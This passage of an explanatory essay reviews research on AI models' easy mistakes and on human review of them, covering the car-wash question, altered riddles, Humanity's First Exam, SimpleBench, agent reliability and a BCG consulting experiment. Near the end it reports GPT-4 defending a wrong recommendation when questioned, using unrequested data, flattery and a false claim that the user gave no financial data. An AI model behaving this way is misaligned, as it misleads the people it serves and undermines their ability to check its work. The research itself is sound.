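Jo then tried the same instruction on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). The model was right in all 100 trials when the instruction was in a ten-line prompt. When the instruction was in the prompt of over 60 lines that runs a real interview-coaching product, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

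Jo blames other lines in the long prompt, such as one about leading with specifics, for making the model more likely to answer before it has reasoned. One answer from the product first recommended walking, then noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. The explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing those lines or moving the instruction. Jo also didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without the instruction, so the perfect score may be due more to the newer model than to the prompt.

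Neither study included a question where walking was right, so an instruction that only made the model favour driving would have scored just as well. The task descriptions in the first study suggest that its instruction did more than that.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, dealt with this problem by writing 100 pairs of questions. In one version of each, a hidden requirement rules out the tempting option, as the need for the car rules out walking. In the other, a change of a few words removes the requirement, for example by replacing a couch that someone has to move with a lamp. The researchers measured how well each model told the two versions apart:

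S = P(cautious option when the requirement applies) − P(cautious option when it doesn't)

A perfect model has an S of 1. A model that always chooses the cautious option, such as driving, gets every question of the first kind right but has an S of 0.

| | Right when the requirement applies | Right when it doesn't | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 0.82 |
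| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 0.87 |

The human figures somewhat overstate people's accuracy, because the researchers kept only pairs on which most of the raters agreed. All ten models tested made more mistakes by applying a nonexistent requirement than by missing a real one. But they still had trouble when something had to be at the destination. When someone needed new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. These results are for the models as they stood in July 2026. In Kelly and colleagues' later test, the best models rarely failed the easy questions.

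Li and colleagues then tested three general instructions, such as to list the conditions the goal requires, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model clearly improved S, by 0.04. The instruction to list conditions had seemed to raise GPT-5.4's score by 9 points on a looser set of questions, but on the matched pairs it mostly made the model more cautious where caution was unnecessary.

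### Three explanations

One explanation for all these mistakes is that models recall a memorised answer. The best evidence for this comes from *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation.

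To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each of nine models the first 40% of each riddle and asked for the rest. Some models could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

Memory of a particular text can't explain the original car-wash failures, since the question had no famous earlier version. Here a second explanation fits better, which is that the distance has too much influence on the answer. Li and colleagues tested this on seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated a score:

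s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the distance should matter. A trip to the car wash requires the car at any distance, so a model that treated this need as decisive would favour driving by about the same amount at every distance. None of the seven models did this. Their preference for walking weakened in much the same way for both trips as the distance grew, and the need for the car lowered it only somewhat.

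For a coffee shop 10 metres away, the model Qwen3-32B had a score of 8.4, or odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking. For a car wash at the same distance, the score was 4.9, or about 130 to 1. The purpose of the trip made a large difference, but the model still strongly favoured walking. It first favoured driving to the car wash at 2 kilometres.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven that preferred driving to a car wash 100 metres away. It only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to change its preference. These scores measure what a model would answer without reasoning first, and they don't always match its written answers. When Wunderlich had the same model give reasons with its choice, it was right only once in ten tries.

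SaliTrap gives the second explanation some further support, because models avoided fewer traps in items with more numbers. But the items also differed in other ways, so the extra numbers may not have caused the failures.

The third explanation is that the model treats the unusual wording as the user's mistake and answers the question it infers the user meant. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) changes the Fibonacci puzzle, about how fast a pair of rabbits multiplies, by making the rabbits permanently infertile. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, concluded that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and gave the usual growing numbers. Malek and colleagues also report answers that acknowledged a change to a puzzle and then tried to justify giving the old solution.

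Correcting a user's slip is often helpful, and some altered riddles look like slips. One used by Fascendini and colleagues describes a boat full of people with more than one person on board, and asks how that is possible. Nobody would normally ask that, so looking for a hidden meaning is understandable. Models may therefore be treating the changes as mistakes. This would also fit the memorisation result, since a model that knows the original well has more reason to take a change for a typing error. Telling models that every word is deliberate would help to distinguish correcting a supposed error from repeating a memorised answer.

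The car-wash question makes sense as written, so the answers to it can't be explained by models assuming the user misworded it. For most of the altered puzzles, the most convincing explanation is that models recall the familiar version, with some deliberate correction of the wording. The short distance better explains the car-wash answers, because it makes walking seem sensible.

### People answer the wrong question too

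People also answer a familiar question instead of the one they were asked. In the Moses illusion, which Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described in 1981, people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answer two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. The illusion disappears if the question names someone as unlike Noah as Richard Nixon. Models likewise get an altered puzzle wrong when it closely resembles the original.

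Politeness does not seem to explain why people overlook the wrong name. Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit found in 1991 that people still missed many of the wrong names when they knew that some questions contained one and had to point it out. They had apparently compared the question only loosely with what they remembered.

Schoolchildren make a mistake much like those in SaliTrap. When French researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age, many added the numbers and answered 36.

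People make a different kind of mistake on the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. People who answer 10 cents have replaced the problem with an easier one in which the bat simply costs $1. o1 did the opposite on the Linda problem, replacing an easy question with a harder, familiar one.

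Fascendini and colleagues found the same contrast when they gave their riddles to 100 people:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original riddles solved | 84.9% | 50.5% |
| Altered riddles solved | 50.7% | 80.5% |
| Altered riddles answered with a trick | 49.7% | 11.6% |

The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, which probably lowered their scores, since reasoning models did better on Malek and colleagues' trivial puzzles. Even so, the models were 68% accurate overall and the people 66%, though they made very different mistakes. Using the models' answers for the original riddles and the people's for the altered ones would give about 83%. But this requires knowing which riddles were altered, and recognizing that is much of what the test measures.

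The errors are therefore less alien than they look. People and models both respond to a familiar pattern instead of the actual question. The models' errors look strange because models have memorized many more patterns, including the solutions to puzzles that most people find hard, and apply them to questions that need only an ordinary reading.

### Checking the answer against the question

Advice to walk 50 metres looks sensible to anyone who has forgotten that the purpose of the trip is to wash the car. A reviewer therefore has to read the question as carefully as the answer, just as someone checking an image model has to see the picture. This is much harder when the crucial fact is on page 12 of a customer's file than when the question is one line long.

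A simple follow-up question can lead a model to correct its mistake, but a person has to notice the mistake before asking. When Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 trials without instructions.

Warning reviewers about a particular mistake can lead them to find it where there is none. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to their paired questions. When its instructions described the hidden requirement, it wrongly rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to questions that no longer had it. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes in 480 gradings. A human reviewer might be less rigid, but the study didn't test one with the same instructions.

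Reviewers who trusted their own answers would also do harm, since people solved only half of the original riddles, while the models solved 85%. A safer rule is to let reviewers reject an answer only if they can point to the words in the question that it overlooks. In the altered Linda problem, they could point to the statement that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and in the car-wash question, to the user's stated wish to wash the car. Under this rule, a reviewer couldn't reject the horse's name as the solution to the cowboy riddle merely because it seems silly.

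## Humanity's First Exam: whether larger models and longer reasoning remove easy mistakes

Companies have since replaced many of the models that failed the altered riddles, and some of the researchers who tested those models had turned off step-by-step reasoning. Newer, larger models that reason for longer might no longer make such mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam*, the Google DeepMind benchmark of November 2026, is the most direct test of this so far. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 recent models 544 easy questions, six times each, and repeated the test with the models doing less reasoning.

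### Choosing questions that models fail

The researchers started with social media posts of elementary mistakes by new models. They sorted these mistakes into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, reordering letters and working out where an arrow points, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models available in mid-2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, which left 321 questions.

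They then wrote variations on each question to form families that test the same skill. One family starts with a picture of a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter in every word. Its variations use other pictures and ask about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, or the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. At least one of seven models also had to fail each variation. The researchers managed to write four such variations for all but six questions.

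To make sure the questions were easy, they gave each original to four people, who could use pen and paper but no calculator or search engine. They dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people solved the original. They dropped another 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key. They then removed one variation from each remaining family, either a flawed one or the one that was easiest for models. That left 136 families of four questions, 79 of them with pictures.

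This selection process makes failures much more common on the benchmark than in ordinary use. Five models each tried every original question four times, for a total of 20 tries per question. If every try had an independent 1% chance of failing, a question would have had an 18% chance of qualifying. At a 10% failure rate, the chance would have been 88%. The benchmark excludes by design any question that the models always answered correctly, so its scores can't be converted into an error rate for everyday easy questions without knowing how many such questions the models get right.

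The bias is weaker for the newest models. Sixteen of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so nobody chose a question because one of those models had failed it. These models may still share weaknesses with older models from the same companies.

### Right once and right every time

Single-try accuracy is the share of all runs that a model gets right. The benchmark's main score is stricter. It estimates how often a model would be right on all sixteen attempts if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. Since the researchers ran each question six times, they calculated the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all right:

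score for one question = C(*x*, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here *x* is the number of right answers, and C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four runs from *n*. A model that is right six times out of six scores 1. One mistake lowers the score to 5/15, and two lower it to 1/15. A family's score is the product of its four question scores, and the final score is the average over all 136 families.

By this measure, the top five models score between 80.5% and 92.4%, but they get 96% to 98% on a single try. The table compares the score with what a model would get if every try at every question had the same independent chance of success.

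| Model | Right on a single try | Expected on all sixteen if mistakes were independent | Measured on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 25.6% |

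If the mistakes of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were spread randomly across the questions, it would have scored about 70% (0.978 to the sixteenth power). It scored 92.4%, so its mistakes must cluster on a few questions. The published scores imply that it got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong all six times, which accounts for about 66 of its 73 wrong answers.

Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question again would therefore rarely correct a mistake. It would expose one only if the model gave a different wrong answer each time, and the scores don't show whether it did. Weaker models are less consistent. Four tries at a question with GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, would give a mix of right and wrong answers about a quarter of the time, so comparing the answers would often show that some were wrong. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the all-sixteen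 score comes from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

The answer key may be wrong for some of the questions that the best model always fails, just as some ImageNet pictures had the wrong label. An AI model that reviewed the failures flagged about 3% of all wrong answers as possibly correct. The share could be higher for the best model, because it makes fewer mistakes and the same few faulty questions would account for more of them.

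Asking a different question about the same skill is more likely to get a right answer. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on only one of the four questions. This gives some support to Schneier and Sanders's suggestion of asking a model the same thing in different words, but only indirectly, because the questions in a family often have different pictures and answers.

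Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability is rarely why leading models fail, since the models get at least one of sixteen attempts right in practically every family of questions. That standard is generous, because a model could easily meet it while always failing one of the four questions in a family. The conclusion fits GPT-6 Luna's erratic answers better than the 11 or so questions that GPT-6.2 Astra got wrong every time, which look more like specific things it can't do.

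### People on the same questions

People answered the 136 original questions in the final benchmark correctly 90.8% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models had a higher single-try accuracy. The selection of questions favoured people, because the researchers kept questions that some model had failed and dropped those that fewer than three of four people solved. On all 315 candidate questions, including those later dropped, people were right 80.3% of the time. A reviewer attributed all of the people's mistakes on the final questions to human error rather than ambiguous wording.

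People answered only the original questions, once each, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' scores for being right every time. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of being right on each try would get all sixteen right about 21% of the time, but people's mistakes presumably cluster too.

People and models also found different skills hard, which explains the rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions, at 76%, and best on vision, at 84%. The models averaged 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 83% on vision. Only the order of the categories is comparable, because people answered all 315 candidate questions and the 18 models answered only the 136 that were kept. But the five models used to choose the questions showed the same order as the 18 when tested on all 315, which makes the reversal more credible.

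Reviewers also can't use human agreement to decide which questions to check. The models answered correctly in 89% of attempts at questions that all four people had solved, and in 93% of attempts at questions that only three had solved.

If a reviewer answered each of these questions afresh and replaced every GPT-6.2 Astra answer that differed, accuracy would fall from 97.8% to the reviewer's own 90.8%. When wrong answers and wrong overrides do equal harm, review helps only if the reviewer's catch rate is more than 44 times the false-override rate. Here it would be only about ten times as high.

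The reviewer would do better to look again at each disagreement and overrule the model only after finding what it missed, such as a mug behind another mug. If the reviewer catches about 90% of the model's mistakes, this helps as long as they wrongly replace fewer than about 2% of its right answers. But it is slow. People typically took about a minute on a vision question, so the reviewer would spend about 50 minutes for each mistake corrected. Each correction would take much longer on ordinary questions, because these were picked to make models fail.

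### What longer reasoning fixes

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Raising this setting from low to high increased the all-sixteen score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55.1% to 97.5%. On vision questions, the score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

The other models show a similar split. Across all 18 models, more reasoning raised the average score by 28.5 points on following strict instructions and 26 points on rearranging text, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects and 2 points on following arrows and pointers. This is likely because a model can write out a word letter by letter and check each step, but if it misreads a picture, it reasons from the misreading.

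A little reasoning gives most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a small and fast model, scored 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at the low setting and 44.7% at the high one. GPT-6 Astra gained only 2.5 points from more reasoning, and two of Google's models gained nothing measurable. One of these, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 62.1% on vision at the low setting but 47.9% at the highest, though some of that drop may be chance.

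The effect of size is harder to isolate, because Kelly and colleagues compare product tiers, which only roughly match model size. The smallest models, such as GPT-6 Luna, did much worse than flagships such as GPT-6 Astra. But Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored 5 points above its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, a difference within the margin of error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored below the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, partly because safety filters blocked more of its answers, which the benchmark counts as failures.

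Larger models and longer reasoning therefore remove many easy mistakes with text. They have helped less with pictures, although the best model has made clear progress there too. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on vision questions, compared with 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

### How many of these errors are gross

To find out what went wrong, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read one failed answer for each of the 1,492 cases in which a model got a question wrong. It attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misreading a picture. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In another 8%, the tested model solved the familiar version of a changed question or accepted a false premise, as models also do with the altered riddles.

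These errors meet the benchmark's "Shock Value" criterion, but that doesn't make them gross errors. If a model counts 13 overlapping keys on a ring that holds 14, the answer looks fine until someone counts the keys, and a wrong list of five colours for the letters of a neon sign looks fine until someone reads the sign.

About 40% of the failures were near misses of this kind, with a count off by one or a single wrong item in a list. Most of these are plausible errors. If all of them are, at most 60% of the failures could be gross errors. The true share is probably much lower, since a person would often have to trace a path or compare positions to notice the mistake.

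Cases where the model answers the familiar version of a changed question are better candidates for human checks, because a careful reader can point to the detail the model ignored. Some text errors are even easier to catch. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, the model worked out the right result and then wrote a different final answer. A reviewer could see the contradiction by reading the model's working, but nearly all of these failures came from the smallest models.

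These shares are approximate, because the model that assigned the labels was one of the 18 tested. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases but counted only 32% as near misses. Neither model rated how easily a person would notice the error. To measure that, researchers would have to show people the wrong answers mixed with right ones and record which they rejected.

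Most of these checks are still quick compared with checking a legal brief, because redoing the work takes about a minute. The distinction between gross and plausible errors matters more when a reviewer has hundreds of answers to check and only a few seconds for each.

### Accuracy and reliability over time

Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that models made errors on even the easiest questions in almost every task. That may no longer be true of the best models on simple text tasks, since GPT-6.2 Astra answered 98.3% of the questions in the mathematical and rule-following part of *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on all sixteen attempts.

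*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a less encouraging picture of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, and GAIA, which requires web research and work with files. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made some of the software tools fail, and afterwards asked each agent how confident it was.

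They designed their measures so that a more accurate model doesn't automatically look more reliable. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is:

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 whether it succeeds or fails in all five attempts. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. By this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra would be perfectly consistent on the questions it always gets wrong. Those questions count as failures in the all-sixteen score, so that score rises almost automatically when accuracy rises.

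Over the two years, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability only a little. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task and don't always use the same one. Merely rewording an instruction also made many models do worse, even though they handled tool failures well.

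The results on confidence matter most for human review. The newer agents' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates. But on GAIA, they were no better than older agents at assigning higher confidence to tasks they had completed than to tasks they had failed, and some of the newest were worse. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and completes 80% of them is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which tasks to check.

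Rabanser and colleagues left harmful actions out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Recent models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often than older ones. The most common violation was still to charge or refund the wrong amount, which a customer might not notice.

The study is limited as evidence about easy mistakes. Many GAIA tasks are hard, τ-bench had only 26 usable tasks, and the study used only one software setup for each benchmark. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than nearly all the models in the main results of *Humanity's First Exam*.

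That benchmark also shows progress. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 49.7% of the questions correctly on all sixteen attempts, and its successor, Fable 5.2, 73.7%. OpenAI's Sol models rose from 54.2% for GPT-5.6 to 86.9% for GPT-6.2, but the company's small Luna model didn't improve, scoring 28.6% for GPT-5.6 and 25.6% for GPT-6. The gains may look larger than they are because the researchers chose questions that models from mid-2026 and earlier got wrong. This lowers the scores of those models and probably of closely related models with the same weaknesses.

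### A test that people used to win

SimpleBench has a longer record. It consists of just over 200 multiple-choice questions, each with six options, about everyday physics, time and social situations. Many have a trick in the wording. The score is the average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. The table combines an older leaderboard from SimpleBench with one from September 2026, recorded in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). The score for Claude Fable 5 comes from Doroshenko, who tracks AI leaderboards.

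| | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version) | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| Average of nine people | 83.7% |
| Best person | 95.4% |

In about two years, the best score rose from about half the human average to slightly above the human average. GPT-4o had scored barely above chance, presumably because the questions are written to make a wrong option attractive.

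Nine people answered 25 questions each, so the human average has a margin of error of about 5 points, even if we ignore differences between people. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points therefore doesn't show that it has overtaken them. The participants also knew that the questions might contain tricks, and people who weren't warned would probably do worse.

Like *Humanity's First Exam*, SimpleBench shows that the best models still make easy mistakes, but about as often as people do. Average scores don't show whether people and models make the same mistakes. The highest-scoring person got 95.4%, which suggests that a careful reviewer could correct some of the models' answers, but that person answered only some of the questions.

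### Dying out or moving elsewhere

These results could mean that non-humanlike errors are disappearing. The fastest change came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that players must figure out without instructions. When it launched earlier in 2026, every leading model scored under 1%, while people solved all the games, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it reuse its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person.

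The early scores understated the models' ability because the scoring squares the ratio of human steps to model steps. A model that takes 100 steps where a person takes 10 gets 1% for a game it has solved. Even so, an advantage that people had over every model disappeared within months.

The other reading is that the errors are moving to places that nobody has tested yet. Each of these benchmarks consists of tasks that models did badly on when it was written. Companies then target those tasks, their models improve, and researchers look for other failures. New examples have kept turning up. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions that people can answer in seconds, including one similar to the car-wash question that asks whether to walk or drive a rental car to the return lot. ObviousBench's *Where obvious tasks still break language models*, a project from July 2026, uses short questions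 with objective answers. It scores the answer separately from the format, so a right answer with extra words doesn't count as an obvious mistake.

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks such as drawing a dog with five legs. *Humanity's First Exam* leaves out drawing because drawings are harder to grade objectively. It also covers only single questions, and a model that rarely miscounts in a single answer may still miscount somewhere in a task with hundreds of steps. A model could therefore score 100% on *Humanity's First Exam* and still make absurd mistakes in the work an organisation gives it.

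The two readings are compatible, because old mistakes can disappear while new ones appear. New examples are weak evidence of how common such errors are, because more than a billion people use AI, and even a very rare mistake will happen to somebody, who may post it online. The effort needed to find a new failure would be better evidence. Rojas (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google's launch included a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. If the organisers repeated the contest every year and published how many tasks contestants tried for each failure they found, a rising number would be good evidence that the errors are disappearing.

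An organisation can measure its own error rate more directly by checking a random sample of its easy tasks. If it checks 3,000 and finds no mistakes, the rate is very likely below one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checks, so an organisation will usually have to decide about human review for the rarest errors without knowing how often they happen.

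## Consultants using GPT-4 on a task just beyond it

A person can check how many keys are in a picture in about a minute, but professionals also use AI for work that takes much longer to redo. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on such work by researchers from Harvard, MIT and other universities. They gave GPT-4, then the most capable model available, to consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which accepts only about 1% of applicants. GPT-4 helped the consultants a great deal with 18 tasks. On another task, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants without AI did clearly better than those who had it.

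The 758 participants were early in their careers and made up about 7% of BCG's non-managerial consultants. They had good reasons to try hard, because everyone who made an honest effort, except the bottom 5%, earned credit towards their annual bonus, and BCG told supervisors about the top 20%.

Each consultant first did a similar task without AI so that the researchers could measure their skill. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts. One group of 385 consultants did the 18 tasks, and a separate group of 373 did the other task.

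### Launching a shoe

The 18 tasks covered the development of a new shoe, from the first idea to its launch. Consultants had to suggest at least ten shoes for a neglected market or sport, divide the footwear market into segments, draft a press release and write a memo to inspire employees. In earlier trials, GPT-4 had given useful answers to simple prompts for this kind of work.

Three business students graded each answer from 1 to 10. The average grade was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 (30% higher), and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the overview (34% higher). Consultants with GPT-4 completed more than 90% of the tasks, compared with 82% for those without it, and reached the last task about a quarter sooner.

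Business students might be easily impressed by fluent writing, so the researchers also asked people with experience in footwear design to grade the answers. Across all 18 tasks, these graders found slightly larger gains than the students had. When they judged only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gain was just 12% to 14%.

Weaker consultants seemed to benefit most. *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that those who scored in the lower half on the first task improved by 31% with AI, and those in the upper half by 11%. Luck may explain part of this gap, because some people who score low on a first test by chance would do better on the next one anyway.

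### A spreadsheet and some interviews

The other task concerned Kleding, a fictional clothing company with a men's, a women's and a children's brand. Consultants had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words to its chief executive. They had to name one brand to invest in for revenue growth, give reasons and suggest ways to improve that brand. They received a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and a file of interviews with company insiders.

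The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed what the numbers meant. Suppose the children's brand had grown fastest, but a manager mentioned in passing that a single order of school uniforms had caused the jump. The figures would be accurate, but anyone who relied on them alone would choose the wrong brand. Taken together, the two sources supported only one of the three brands.

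The researchers and BCG started with the kind of business case the firm uses in job interviews. They revised it several times until GPT-4 got it wrong when someone simply pasted in the case's instructions, data and interviews. According to the Digital Data Design Institute, GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the case's interviews.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
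|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average grade for persuasiveness and coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Across the two groups with GPT-4, about 65% chose the right brand, so access to GPT-4 raised the share of wrong recommendations from about 16% to 35%. Assuming it helped almost no one who would have been wrong without it, it led nearly a quarter of the consultants who would have been right to choose the wrong brand.

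The overview was meant to help people use GPT-4 well, but it seems to have made their performance worse. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but copying is a plausible explanation. On the shoe tasks, consultants who had seen the overview copied more of GPT-4's text into their answers, and more copying was associated with better grades. Copying more would make answers worse when GPT-4's text is wrong.

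Consultants with GPT-4 finished early even though BCG doesn't reward speed once work is on time. On a case like this one, writing 100 notes with GPT-4 would save about 15 hours of work and add 19 wrong recommendations, or about 48 minutes saved for each extra mistake. Investing in the wrong brand would cost a real company far more than that time is worth.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Business students and BCG consultants outside the experiment graded the notes for persuasiveness. They didn't know which brand was right, and judged only how clear, coherent and convincing each note was.

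GPT-4 made both right and wrong notes more convincing. Without AI, wrong notes averaged 5.3 and right notes just under 6. GPT-4 raised the grades of wrong notes by 1.4 to 1.8 points, after adjustment for the writers' earlier scores and backgrounds, which puts them at about 7. A manager who judged the notes by the strength of their arguments would therefore tend to prefer a wrong note written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it. The comparison is rough because only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong.

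GPT-4's mistake was plausible. It chose the wrong one of three clothing brands, but the argument in the note is sensible and uses accurate figures. Someone skimming the note for nonsense would approve it. To find the mistake, they would have to read the interviews and work through the case themselves, which took consultants without AI 38 minutes on average.

The consultants using GPT-4 were well placed to catch its error, since they had all the interviews and plenty of time, and their colleagues usually solved the case without it. In Allegheny County, call workers with their own access to the facts often resisted wrong risk scores. But those workers were given only a number, and they still had to listen to the call. GPT-4 gave the consultants a finished argument, which made it easy to skip the reading that would have revealed its flaws.

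The experiment can't show whether consultants read the interviews and then deferred to GPT-4, or never read them carefully. The difference matters for preventing such mistakes. People who defer might do better if they had to write down their own choice before seeing the AI's, whereas people who skip the reading need a reason to do it, such as having to quote the interviews in the note. Experiments that plant errors in AI advice to doctors give researchers more control over what reviewers see.

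### Better than GPT-4, worse than no GPT-4

Whether these results count against human review depends on the alternative. If GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand to everyone, the consultants rejected its answer about 65% of the time. That is a high rate for a plausible error, and far better than sending GPT-4's recommendation to the chief executive unchecked. But these consultants were writing the note themselves, and a reviewer who only read a finished note would probably catch far fewer errors.

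Giving consultants GPT-4 lowered their chance of getting this task right from 84.5% to 65%. The result supports keeping people on such tasks and not showing them the AI's answer until they have formed their own. A firm could avoid using GPT-4 on tasks it knew GPT-4 would get wrong, but the researchers' main point is that consultants couldn't tell which tasks those were.

### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term "jagged frontier" for this problem in a September 2023 working paper. The frontier separates the tasks AI handles well from those it doesn't. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a professional can lie on opposite sides of it. One of the researchers, Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, told Sana Labs that the frontier keeps changing.

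Industry leaders took up the idea. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of "artificial jagged intelligence" in 2025. In 2024 the AI developer Andrej Karpathy had advised people to use language models for what they do well, watch for jagged edges and keep a human in the loop. The Kleding experiment casts doubt on the last part of that advice, because a human was in the loop for every wrong recommendation.

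The published paper defines the frontier by whether AI helps or harms its users' work, not by what AI can do alone. Taken literally, this means that AI by definition harms people's work outside the frontier. The experiment still tests whether GPT-4 does harm, because the researchers classified each task by GPT-4's performance in pretests before the consultants saw it. The consultants could have ignored GPT-4's wrong answer and done as well as colleagues who worked without AI, but many did not.

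Dell'Acqua and colleagues also suggest that AI is especially likely to mislead people when it does very well on neighbouring tasks. This fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that people misjudge where a capable model will succeed. But the experiment didn't test this idea, because nobody who worked on Kleding had first watched GPT-4 do well on the shoe tasks.

### When consultants questioned the answer

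Some consultants tried to check GPT-4's recommendation by questioning it. Steven Randazzo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original experiment, studied the logs of these conversations. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how 72 consultants asked GPT-4 to explain or justify its advice, or pointed out inconsistencies. GPT-4 seldom reconsidered, and the more they pressed, the more strongly its replies defended the original recommendation.

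GPT-4 usually responded first by adding statistics and other information in favour of the same brand. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says it supplied large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested. If the consultant kept questioning it, GPT-4 became more emotional in its replies, offering apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and openness, but it kept the same conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. In one reply it told the user, "You are correct in your assessment". In another it apologised for the confusion and suggested that the user had not provided any financial data.

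The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". The name suggests a deliberate campaign, but intent can't be determined from the logs. One of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick, blames design choices that make such systems attractive to use. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 supplied more justification because the consultants asked for it.

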